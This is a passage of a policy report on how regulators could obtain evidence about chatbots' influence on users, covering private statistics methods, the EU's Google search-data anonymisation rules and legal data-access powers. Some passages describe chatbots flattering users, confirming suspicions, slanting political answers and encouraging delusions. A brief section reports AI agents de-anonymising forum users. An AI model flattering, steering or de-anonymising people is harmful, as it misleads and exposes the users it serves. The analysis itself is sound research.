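Adding noise to a count is easy, but adding it to a written description is harder. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) solves this by never showing conversations or their summaries to the model that writes the descriptions.

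Urania starts like Clio, with summaries and embeddings, but it groups conversations using a version of k-means that adds noise when it places the centres. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation in a sample from each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the description from the top keywords alone. Whatever that model writes, it cannot reveal more about the conversations than the noisy keywords do. Urania's main advantage over Clio is that its privacy protection does not depend on a model removing names.

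Stronger protection makes the statistics less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran the system on a public collection of a million chats and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. With the weakest protection, it produced about 3,700 groups, and the overlap in topics was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strongest, it produced about 300, and the overlap fell to 0.078. The first step towards stronger protection cut the number of groups by 11 percent but the overlap by 36 percent. This suggests that some kinds of conversation disappeared altogether, though the researchers could not tell which ones.

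Urania did better on other checks, with model judges preferring its descriptions to the unprotected ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. But in separate scoring, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5 as summaries of the original conversations, and a judge comparing two summaries of one conversation can't notice missing topics. Noise can also create a false topic. If an empty group passes the size test because of noise, Urania gives it random keywords, and an official reading the result couldn't tell that the topic was false.

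Even the strongest setting was fairly weak. The ε values for its steps add up to about 5, at which the employer's suspicion could in theory rise from 1 percent to 60 percent. The weakest setting adds up to about 17, which guarantees almost nothing. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person, so for someone with 20 conversations in the data, the worst-case ε is 20 times as large.

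Weak privacy guarantees may still help in practice. Annamalai and colleagues ran their cautious attack on Urania at ε values of 25 and 50, which are too high to give a meaningful guarantee. With Claude models, 48 percent of the attacker's answers were correct at 25 and 65 percent at 50, compared with 100 percent against Clio, because the noise sometimes put unrelated illnesses into the descriptions. With Qwen models, every answer was correct at 50.

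*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since applied Urania to its own users' requests for AI-made images. Newer methods try to recover lost detail. Earlier work mostly counts one attribute at a time, according to *SHIP* (2026), which tests five algorithms with formal guarantees. With such counts, an authority might receive noisy tables of topics and of languages, but not how often speakers of one language asked about elections.

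Noise protects people from those who read the results, but not from the company's own staff. To protect data from staff as well, Google uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can sign a fingerprint of the program it is running, so before sending any data, a phone can check that the program is one outsiders have inspected. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a system that Google already uses, in which a language model summarises the data inside the protected area and only noisy totals come out.

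*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built for training models. Phones encrypt their data, a sealed program holds the keys, and each upload carries a policy limiting which programs may process it. Outsiders can verify the privacy guarantee, which they could not do with earlier systems of this type.

The policy could keep a regulator from answering a new question after an incident, because users' devices may not have approved a program that answers it. Analysts also can't read a few example conversations to see why a number looks odd.

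Sealed hardware can fail too. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an earlier Google paper, cites a 2024 attack that broke AMD's SEV-SNP, one of the two technologies Cheu and colleagues rely on. Most chatbots also run on the provider's servers, which have to process a message to answer it. The servers usually store the message afterwards, and sealing the analysis does not protect that stored copy.

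### Whom the user has to trust

An authority can get statistics in four ways, and each asks users to trust different people.

| Design | Whom the user must trust | What the authority must take on trust | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company counts | The company and its filters | The company's questions and figures | Small groups |
| Noisy counts | The company, which holds the chats and adds the noise | The company's questions, figures and noise | Small groups, and detail in frequent reports |
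| Sealed hardware | The chip maker and whoever inspects the program | That the company put in every conversation | Questions nobody approved in advance |
| Regulator's query run inside the company | The company, and the authority's restraint in what it asks | That the company ran the query on the right conversations | Whatever the reviewers remove |

When a company publishes counts without added noise, users rely on it to remove identifying details, set a sensible minimum group size and anticipate attacks. Adding random noise to the counts protects users even if a reader has other information about them, but only if the company adds the noise it promises. Nobody can check this from a single published figure, since a count of 10,002 looks the same whether the true count was 10,002 or 9,999. An auditor would have to inspect the program that produces the counts.

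Anthropic's pilot, in which no conversation left the company's servers, is the nearest precedent for a regulator's query. Anthropic could object to the researchers' findings only if they compromised privacy, were inaccurate, revealed confidential business information or could help people break its rules. Its staff made the final decisions on what to share. They removed or edited between 1.8 and 3.3 percent of the groups in each study, including descriptions of how users got around safeguards, and told the researchers the reason for each change.

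That arrangement suits academics better than a regulator, which may be investigating the company that does the editing. An auditor could read the removed descriptions inside the company and check the reasons for removing them. The authority's own queries would also need limits. A question like "does this user criticise the government?" would pass every technical safeguard, but the answers would still let a ministry see where its critics are concentrated. Publishing each query after the investigation would discourage such questions, as would a yearly limit on the total ε across an authority's queries.

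The designs work better in combination. A regulator could write the question, an auditor could draw the sample, and the company could run the query and add noise to any figure meant for the public. The exact figures could stay with the auditor, who needs them to check the noise. Sealed hardware would make the company's part easier to verify, but it would not prove that the company had included every conversation.

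### Groups too small to count

Minimum group sizes and added noise hide small groups most, even when the assistant treats those groups worst. Speakers of less common languages are one example. Clio sorted artificial chats in Georgian almost as accurately as those in English (92.7 percent correct against 95.4), so the model's grasp of the language was not the main obstacle. But those chats were spread evenly across 15 languages, whereas in real use some languages have fewer chats and can fall below the minimum size.

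Suppose a provider samples a million conversations, 0.1 percent of them in Welsh, and its report leaves out any group with fewer than 50 users. If 0.51 percent of the 1,000 Welsh conversations concern elections, the sample contains about five, too few to report. Even if the assistant gave Welsh speakers the wrong polling date every time, no published statistic would show it. To reach 50 users, the provider would need about 9,800 Welsh conversations, and more if some users had several. Fifty election conversations would be enough to reveal an error that occurred in every reply, but not a modest slant. If 10 percent of replies were one-sided, the count would be 5, with a noise margin of 3.

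A provider can sample small languages more heavily, as pollsters do with small regions. This is usually the best first step, but it makes each Welsh speaker more likely to be in the data. The provider can also combine several months of data, which delays the finding, possibly until after the vote. Merging Welsh with other small languages hides the problem in an average. If Welsh made up 5 percent of the merged group, and half the Welsh replies and 2 percent of the others were wrong, the merged error rate would be 4.4 percent. An official might notice a problem but would not know which language it was in.

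Providers should avoid guessing which group a user belongs to. In Zaman and Garimella's test, the model recognised only half of the women and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, and it often mistook Pakistani users for Americans or Britons. A table by gender or age built on such guesses would put many conversations in the wrong group, most often those of the people the table was meant to make visible. Clio avoids one sensitive breakdown by not supporting analysis by location. This is inconvenient for an election authority, which would have to identify a state's voters from what they wrote.

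Precise figures can also harm a small group without exposing any member. A report might show that speakers of one language ask unusually often about avoiding deportation. This would identify nobody, but it could bring more police to their neighbourhoods. Differential privacy doesn't protect against this harm, because the result would be almost the same whether or not any one person took part. Someone has to decide whether to publish such a figure, and representatives of the group should have a say.

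For many small groups, an authority would learn more from tests than from published statistics. For example, Welsh-speaking testers can ask the assistant the same election questions in Welsh and English and compare the answers, without using anyone's private conversations. They could find a wrong polling date in an afternoon, but to learn how many people had received it, the authority would need the exact count from the provider, given in confidence and kept out of the public report.

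## Releasing the text of what users type

Counts and group descriptions leave out people's own words, which an authority may want in order to see how users phrased a question or what they already believed. The standard example of the risk in releasing those words is from 2006, when the American internet company AOL published search logs with each user's name replaced by a code number, so readers could still link all of one person's searches. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital marketing, gives the example of a user who had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing subdivision. Together these searches leave few candidates, though none would identify the person alone. Journalists identified individual users by reading such sequences, according to a legal analysis, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*.

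Chat logs can be even riskier, because one long message may contain as many clues to the writer's identity as weeks of searches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), researchers gave AI agents anonymous profiles from the forums Hacker News and Reddit and let them search the open web. The agents identified 25 to 67 percent of the people, and 70 to 90 percent of the names they proposed were right.

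The most detailed official rules for releasing users' words are in the European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 on Google search data. The decision applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law meant to keep the largest platforms open to competition. Article 6(11) of the DMA obliges Google to give rival search engines anonymised data on what people type, which results they see and what they click. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers on the case, explains that Google has more than 90 percent of the European market and improves its search engine with data that no rival can match.

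The decision therefore aims to promote competition between search engines, not to monitor the influence of AI. It covers chatbots with a search function only as possible recipients, so OpenAI could apply for Google's data, but the decision doesn't oblige it to release any ChatGPT conversations. An authority interested in chatbots can still learn from the case, because the Commission had to specify in numbers what it considered safe to hand over.

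### Google's thirty-user rule

Google has offered rivals a dataset of search queries since March 2024. It originally included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, a rule called a frequency threshold. If 30 people have typed the same words, the words alone can't identify one of them. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, points out that the rule is also easy to audit, because a regulator or court needs to check only one number.

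Google told the Commission in December 2023 that this rule and a smaller threshold for results removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries, but only 30 to 40 percent of query volume. The two figures differ because a few popular queries account for much of the volume. If a million people search for "weather" and ten others each type something that nobody else has typed, the rule removes ten of the 11 unique queries, or 91 percent, but only 0.001 percent of all searches. PPC Land reports the Commission's finding that, over 13 months, between 80 and 90 percent of queries were each typed by only one user.

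Rival search engines wanted the rare queries most, since they can already answer the popular ones. In two years Google found one licensee, which bought only a small sample. The privacy rule was one of several reasons. The data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, a full quarterly dataset cost between about €1.6 million and €9.9 million, and Google did not accept chatbot providers as customers. But Desfontaines, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, calls the anonymisation method the biggest problem. He is a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design a replacement, so he has a stake in that judgement.

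The thirty-user rule would be good enough for some purposes. An authority that wanted a list of the most common election questions could ask a chatbot provider to apply the rule, and would get questions such as "who should i vote for" without learning anything about who asked them.

### The Commission's four steps

The Commission's method applies to individual records, each containing one query with its date, place, device, results and clicks. Google has to run each day's records through four steps and send out the remaining records in random order.

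It begins by removing identifiers, including account names, IP addresses and device numbers, along with the exact time of the search. This step would remove AOL's code number. Desfontaines considers it the most important step, because it breaks each person's search history into separate queries mixed in with everyone else's.

Google then filters the text with software that treats each full name, street address, phone number, bank account number or similar detail as one term and splits the rest of the query into words. A query made up of a person's name, a Brussels address, a phone number and the words "communications department" would have five terms. Google may release the query only if every term is on a list of terms, each of which more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area have included in their searches over 13 months. Otherwise, it removes the whole record. Google also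 drops any query that is longer than 95 percent of unique queries in the same language. For English, Desfontaines puts this cap between 50 and 75 characters. Long queries are more likely to be private documents that someone has pasted into the search box by accident.

Next, Google replaces the user's location with a statistical region, which normally has 150,000 to 800,000 people, and records the device only as desktop, mobile or tablet. It then checks whether at least 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same region, device type and language. If there were fewer, it gives only the user's country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record. According to the Commission, 95 percent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000.

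In the last step, Google may link up to three queries from the same person, so that rivals can see how people correct a failed search. It may do this only if the user clicked a suggestion such as "did you mean" or typed a new query that contains the previous one. In AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions as in a chat, Google shares only the first query of each session.

The Commission's word filter removes between 10 and 20 percent of unique queries, far fewer than Google's rule does. Raising the threshold from 50 users to 100 would add less than 10 percentage points to that share.

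These measures protect only the person who typed the query. If Alice searches for Bob, the recipient must not be able to find out that she did, but Bob's name may stay in the data if enough people have searched for it. Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, the EU body of privacy regulators, confirmed this reading in a letter to the Commission. She added that the EU's general privacy law still protects Bob, so recipients must follow it when they handle his name.

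### The two-hour claim

Google attacked the method within weeks of the Commission's first draft in April 2026. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a senior scientist at Google, wrote to the Commission that a Google team had re-identified users in under two hours, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. The company told journalists that it had matched some of those users to sensitive details such as pregnancy. Google has an interest in keeping its data from rivals, but Brave, a rival search provider, also criticised the draft in TechRadar's *Google is not collaborative* for failing to protect users from re-identification.

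The draft's privacy protections were weaker than the final decision's. It allowed location areas as small as 3 square kilometres and required only 50 users to share the same location, device and language. Desfontaines acknowledges that some of Google's experiments suggested too much risk. The Commission responded with larger regions, the 1,000-user minimum and the removal of advertisers' links, so the two-hour claim doesn't apply directly to the final rules. But attacks that relied on the wording of queries might still work, because the Commission kept the 50-user word filter and the length cap.

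The two sides also disagree about what counts as failure. The Commission accepts that altering the data will leave some risk. It would consider that risk too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty;
- pick a record at random and have a significant chance of identifying its author with high certainty;
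- identify a large number of users with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

The Commission concluded that none of Google's examples met any of these tests. Google had 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts search one week of Irish data for the worst cases, whereas the tests concern a chosen person, a random record or large numbers of people. In a week of data from the whole European Economic Area, Google counted about 2,400 queries that contained a name and an exact address, before applying the 50-user filter. The Commission took this as evidence that such queries are extremely rare. It also noted that nobody had established how many of the addresses were private homes.

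Both positions are reasonable. Google showed that some people could be exposed, and the Commission showed that any given person is unlikely to be. But the tests don't include numerical thresholds for "significant" or "high", so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same experiment. A regulator that used the tests for chat logs would need to set those thresholds before anyone ran an attack.

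Two outside experts working for the Commission tried to link separate queries back to one person, as readers of AOL's data had done. In one experiment, a language model proposed 30,000 groups of queries that might come from the same person, and the experts read the five most sensitive. Many groups were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody, but five is a small sample, even if they were the most sensitive.

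The other experiment measured how often linking succeeded. Among 1,000 queries, the chance of correctly linking queries on a similar topic was as low as 10 percent. For unrelated queries, such as those about numb fingers and a landscaper, the result was close to random guessing. For nearly identical queries in a group of 5,000, the experts' report gave a success rate of 20 percent, but Google pointed out that the correct figure was about 50 percent. The Commission called this a clerical error, because the experts had meant a group of 50,000. Google also objected that the experts had focused on English queries and same-day searches. A recipient may keep the data for 13 months, so an attacker would have much more time and material than the experts tested. Desfontaines helped design and test the method, which is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiments.

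Lison and colleagues point out that the filter checks each word separately, so a query made entirely of common words can pass even if only one person has ever typed it. Larger groups do not solve this problem. Thousands of people use each word in a query like "pregnant teacher leipzig strike", but a colleague who saw all four together might know who had typed them. Lison and colleagues were writing about the April draft, but the filter in the final decision still checks terms separately.

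They would prefer a rule that counts how many people share the whole record, and alters rare queries instead of deleting them. In May, Google similarly offered to replace each rare query with the closest common one. The Commission objected that this changes the meaning. In its example, a search for a bus from Dundrum to Red Cow, two places in Dublin, lost the word "bus". The loss would be worse in a study of political influence. If "why did the greens lie about rents" became "greens rents", the query would no longer contain the accusation, which is evidence of what the user already believed.

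Differential privacy would give a firmer guarantee, but Desfontaines rejected it here because it would leave too little useful data for search engines.

### Contracts and audits

The Commission relies on contracts to reduce the remaining risk from low to "insignificant". A recipient must keep the data in a separate computing environment and may not combine it with other data, pass it on or try to identify anyone. It may use the data only to improve its search service, not for advertising or for training a general-purpose AI model. It must log every access and delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor must approve these arrangements before the first delivery and check them again within six months, then every year.

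Google argued that contracts cannot make up for data that still identifies people. Recipients run search engines with their own logs, often about the same users, and Google doubted that anyone could reliably detect a company secretly matching those logs to the released data. That doubt is fair, because an auditor can more easily find a forbidden copy of the dataset than catch an employee who recognises a neighbour's search during ordinary work. Contracts also do nothing to stop a thief, which is why Lison and colleagues warn against treating them as a substitute for altering the data.

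The argument for contracts is that they change the recipient's incentives. A search company caught breaking the rules would lose data it had paid for and built its products around. That threat would have much less effect on a government agency that received chat logs, because the agency has no licence fee or market position to lose.

Nobody has tried the arrangement yet. Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). On 29 September Google challenged the order in the EU court in Luxembourg and asked for it to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The Commission plans to review the measures every two years and can reopen the case earlier if new tests reveal a weakness.

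### A political question and a personal chat

Two invented messages can illustrate how the two sets of rules would affect evidence of influence. The first is a question of 39 characters, "which party will lower rents in leipzig". The second has 149 characters and comes from the middle of a long conversation with a chatbot: "Since the divorce I talk to you most nights. My sister says I'm paranoid about the clinic, but you agreed with me. Should I still vote for her party?"

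| Check | Question about rents | Message about the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Google: 30 users typed the same text | Probably fails | Fails |
| Commission: more than 50 users have searched for each term | Passes | Passes |
| Commission: length cap of 50 to 75 characters | Passes | Fails |
| Commission: 1,000 users share region, device and language | Passes, perhaps only for Germany as a whole | Already removed |
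| Commission: link to the next message | Only if the next one repeats the question's text | Already removed |

Google's rule would probably remove both messages and leave an authority with the most common political questions. The Commission's rules would keep the question about rents, along with its date, a broad location and the links the user clicked. From many such records, an investigator could see whether one party's pages moved up the results after an update and whether people clicked them more often, which would be useful evidence about a search engine.

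The message about the clinic is more relevant to someone investigating chatbots, because it suggests that the assistant confirmed a suspicion, came between the user and her family, and may have affected her vote. The length cap removes this message even though it contains only common words.

Shorter messages would not preserve the conversation either. If the user had written "my sister says i'm paranoid", then "but you agreed with me" and then "so should i vote for her", each message could pass the word filter and the length cap. Google would not link them, because none contains the one before. Under the AI Mode rule, it would drop everything after the first message. Without that rule, it would release the three as separate lines among those of at least 1,000 people, and a reader could not tell that one user wrote all three.

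The data fields that PPC Land describes cover links, page layout and users' clicks, but not the wording of AI-written answers. An investigator could learn that someone had asked about rents in Leipzig, but not whether the assistant had favoured a party. For now the rules also leave out Gemini. The Commission regards it as a way into Google Search but has put off deciding how Google should share Gemini's data.

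A regulator could try to adapt the method by calculating the length cap from chatbot messages instead of searches. The cap would then let 95 percent of unique messages through, including many long and personal ones, so privacy would depend mostly on the word filter. Suppose a five-word search has an 85 percent chance of passing that filter, which is in line with the Commission's figures. A 100-word message is as long as 20 such searches, so if its words were equally rare, its chance of passing would be 0.85 to the 20th power, or about 4 percent. The real figure would probably be higher, because ordinary prose contains fewer names and misspellings than searches do.

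The messages that passed the filter would be a poor sample for studying harm. If a user and a chatbot had made up a name for an imagined conspiracy, nobody else would have typed it, and the filter would delete every message containing it. Plainly worded messages about a divorce, an illness and a job could pass and still identify the writer. They would also expose relatives, since the filter lets common first names through as ordinary words, and the Commission's method was not meant to hide the people a user writes about.

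Talus warned in her letter that the measures might not transfer easily to other cases or be sufficient there. An election authority could not apply for Google's dataset, because recipients must run a search engine and may use the data only to improve it. If the authority drew up its own rules for chats, it would face a conflict between useful data and privacy that the search case mostly avoids. Queries that aren't linked to one another are still very useful for improving a search engine, but a chatbot's influence on someone often becomes visible only when their messages are read in order. Reading users' queries that way is also how AOL's users lost their anonymity. An authority that needs whole conversations would do better to have a few approved people read them under supervision than to release them.

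## Legal powers to demand data, and limits on their use

Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations in 2026, though no law required it to. An authority needs a legal power to get similar evidence from an unwilling company. The table lists the main powers governments could use against a chatbot provider.

| Power | When an authority can use it | What it reaches | What refusal can cost |
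|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act (DSA): data access, Article 40 | To check compliance, with a reasoned request | Any data needed for the check | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| DSA: information request, Article 67 | To enforce the Act against the largest services | Whatever information the request specifies | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| DSA: inspection, Article 69 | To enforce the Act against the largest services | Premises, records, algorithms and staff | Up to 1%, plus daily penalties |
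| DSA: monitoring, Article 72 | To check compliance | Databases, algorithms and documents the company must keep | Up to 1% |
| EU, AI Act: document request, Article 91 | To check a model provider's compliance | Model documentation and other necessary information | Up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act: evaluation, Article 92 | When documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk | The model itself, through an API or source code | Up to 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher |
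| US: Federal Trade Commission order | To study an industry, without suspecting anyone | Written answers and company records | A court order and a daily fine |
| US: state attorney general's lawsuit | When the state alleges a breach of its law | Whatever the court lets the state collect | Court sanctions |
| Britain: Ofcom information notice | To carry out duties under the Online Safety Act | Information from services the Act covers | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
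| China: inspection of generative AI services | As part of routine supervision | Training data, labelling rules and algorithms | Warnings or suspension of the service |

### Demands under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act, as published by the Council of the EU, lets the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where a company has its EU base demand data from the companies that run these services. For OpenAI, that coordinator is Ireland's Media Commission, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

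Either regulator can send a reasoned request with a deadline, and the company must give access to the data needed to check compliance. The regulator does not have to suspect a breach. Article 40 does not list which data regulators may request, so a request could cover a log of prompt changes, weekly counts or the text of conversations, provided the regulator can explain why it needs them.

An information request puts more pressure on a company when it carries a daily penalty. If the Commission sends a simple request, it can fine the company for a false answer but not for failing to answer. If it adopts a formal decision, a company that doesn't answer can face a fine of up to 1 percent of annual turnover, plus a penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day without an answer. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the fine could reach €200 million and the daily penalty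 about €2.7 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the company at least 14 days to respond to its preliminary findings. A company could therefore withhold an answer through the last weeks of an election campaign, and could estimate in advance how much it would have to pay.

Inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and require an explanation of its algorithms. The weakness of the filing scheme described earlier is that the prompt log may not match the instructions the live system uses. Engineers who joined an inspection could check whether it does.

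Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases, appoint outside experts and require a company to keep documents. An authority that starts with system prompts may later need conversations, and a retention order could stop the provider from deleting them in the meantime. However, the retention power refers only to "documents", so a company could argue that it does not cover chats.

Suppose that in March 2027, shortly before the French presidential election, outside monitors find that ChatGPT's answers to stable political questions have shifted. The Commission could order OpenAI to keep its records, demand the log of changes by formal decision and request daily counts of election conversations. It would have reason to request the text of conversations only if these records and its own test accounts left the cause unclear. The Act requires a "reasonable period" for each answer but does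 not specify a number of days. If the Commission allowed a month, the answers might arrive after the vote.

### Risk assessments and audits

Some useful evidence should exist before any regulator asks for it, because very large services must assess their risks every year, including effects on elections and on users' mental well-being. They must also do this before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A new memory feature might qualify, but a one-line edit to a system prompt probably would not, even though such edits can change answers to political questions overnight. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that these assessments may be more dynamic for generative AI than for traditional platforms because the technology changes quickly, and that companies have little guidance on them.

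The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them to the regulator on request. If OpenAI ran persuasion tests or counted flattering replies for its assessment, the Commission could ask for the tests and counts themselves, not only OpenAI's summary.

An independent organisation must also audit the company every year at the company's expense, with access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters it audits in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. An auditor with this access could run the blind check of classifiers described earlier without taking any conversations out of the company.

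Published assessments reveal less. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that Google had expanded its list of risks to include people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But they caution that the reports do not establish whether companies keep users safe. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made with Grok, discussed such images mainly as a problem created elsewhere.

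Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The repeated rating shows that an unfavourable audit may not change a company's behaviour.

The public may not see OpenAI's first assessment until 2028. Companies must send an assessment to regulators when they finish it, but they can wait up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish it. They may also remove confidential material from the public version, as long as they give regulators the full text and their reasons for the removals.

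### The AI Act and the model

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services, while the AI Act also covers the models behind them. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that model providers must draw up, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. For the most advanced models, this includes the evidence behind companies' manipulation assessments under the Code of Practice.

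The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Office can appoint outside experts and request access through an API, source code or other technical means. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

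Such access would help an investigator find the source of a slant. If the model gives slanted answers even without the app's system prompt, memory and filters, the slant probably comes from training. The power does not cover users' conversations. The Office could try to request statistics about those conversations as "additional information", but it would have to link the request to one of the provider's duties under the AI Act.

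The Digital Omnibus amendments have since widened the Office's role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office is now the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into services the Commission has designated under the DSA. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Commission therefore supervises ChatGPT under both laws. But Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators use data obtained through it only to check compliance with the DSA. Read literally, this means that officials who found signs of illegal manipulation in that data could not use it in an AI Act case and would have to request it again under the AI Act.

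### Which ChatGPT conversations the designation covers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the three services have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put ChatGPT's search audience in the EU at 159.1 million people in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported a monthly average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, more than four times the threshold for designation.

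Both figures count only users of ChatGPT's search features, and many conversations never involve a web search. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts, "including by searching the web". Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out that the designation refers simply to ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the duties apply to the whole service or only to its search features.

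On the narrow reading, the duties apply only when ChatGPT searches. A model that answers from its training does not visit any websites, and the Commission relied on a count of search users to establish that ChatGPT was large enough. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, the commentator Barata argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. He would separate tools that help people search from those that write elaborate answers, even if those answers began with a search. As a precedent, Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service.

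On the broad reading, the duties cover the whole assistant. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that a model trained on much of the internet stores and retrieves knowledge much like a search index, and that people use both to find information. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also argues for defining a search engine by its function. But by this argument, an encyclopedia would also count as a search engine because it answers questions, even though nobody can use it to search all websites.

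Vermeulen and Lemoine offer a better argument for broad coverage. OpenAI must assess risks from the "related systems" of its service, and chat without search might count as one. This argument is fairly strong, because the same model can write answers with and without search, and a change in its training could slant both. On this view, the Commission could demand test results, system prompts and change logs for the whole assistant, because it needs them to understand the search answers. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for the text of conversations that never involved a search.

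The choice of reading matters a great deal for influence risk. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT used search for 46 percent of queries, so the narrow reading could exclude about half of all use. It would probably include the previous section's invented question about rents in Leipzig but exclude the message about the divorce and the clinic, which contains more evidence of dependence. Both messages could also occur in the same conversation. The narrow reading would also let a provider reduce regulators' access by making its assistant search less often.

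If OpenAI's first risk assessment leaves out chat without search, the Commission will have to accept the omission or contest it. OpenAI could also go to court, though a challenge would not automatically suspend its duties. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that Zalando and Amazon both lost challenges in the EU's General Court to their designations and have appealed. Amazon won a temporary delay to its duty to publish advertising data, but the Court of Justice overturned it. OpenAI was not among the challengers that Peers listed in October.

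The AI Act partly fills the gap, because the AI Office supervises ChatGPT whether or not it searches the web. It also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban would cover deliberate steering in any chat, but it is less suited to unplanned flattery.

### American, British and Chinese powers

The United States has no general equivalent of the DSA, so its authorities rely on older consumer-protection powers. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The companies had to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they profit from engagement and what they do with the personal information people reveal.

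The FTC used section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it order companies to provide information for an industry study even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. But it mainly receives companies' own accounts of their conduct, and the penalty for not responding is small. The statute originally set the penalty at $100 a day, now adjusted for inflation, so the threat of a court order matters more.

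A state attorney general who sues must allege a breach of the law, but can then obtain evidence through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions. The states would have good reason to request OpenAI's internal counts of delusional conversations and its safety tests to check these claims. A judge would settle disputes about what OpenAI must hand over. If the states win, they can seek financial penalties and changes to the product. Discovery can give states extensive access to a company's files, but it begins only after people have alleged harm, and the public may never see the records if the parties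 settle.

Britain's Online Safety Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from the services the Act covers. At a coroner's request, Ofcom can also ask how a child who has died used a service. Parliament wrote the Act in 2023 for search engines and services where users share content, so chatbots that offered neither search nor content sharing raised the same problem as under the EU definition.

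China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors. Providers must also stop generating illegal content and report it to the authorities, and their output must uphold "core socialist values". The same rules therefore let officials demand information about a model and limit what the model may say, a combination that critics of government access in other countries fear.

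### Privacy and the twenty million conversations

The privacy objection is that people did not write their chats for officials, and that any new access creates another copy that can leak. European data protection law considerably strengthens this objection. It treats information about health and political opinions as especially sensitive, so a regulator needs a specific legal ground to process it, such as a substantial public interest set out in law. The regulator must also show that it needs the data and could not manage with less.

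US courts have already allowed access on a much larger scale. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in a copyright case 20 million ChatGPT conversations, as Christakis recounts in the second part of his study. Nearly all came from people with no part in the dispute. Within three months, the demand had grown by 108 million de-identified conversations. Christakis concludes that a chatbot conversation is legally an ordinary record, without the protection the same words would have in a doctor's or lawyer's office.

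If ChatGPT users discuss elections as often as Claude users did in September 2026, about 102,000 of the 20 million conversations are about elections or voting. Lawyers in a copyright case may therefore hold more conversations about politics than any election authority does, though they have no reason to study whether ChatGPT influenced users.

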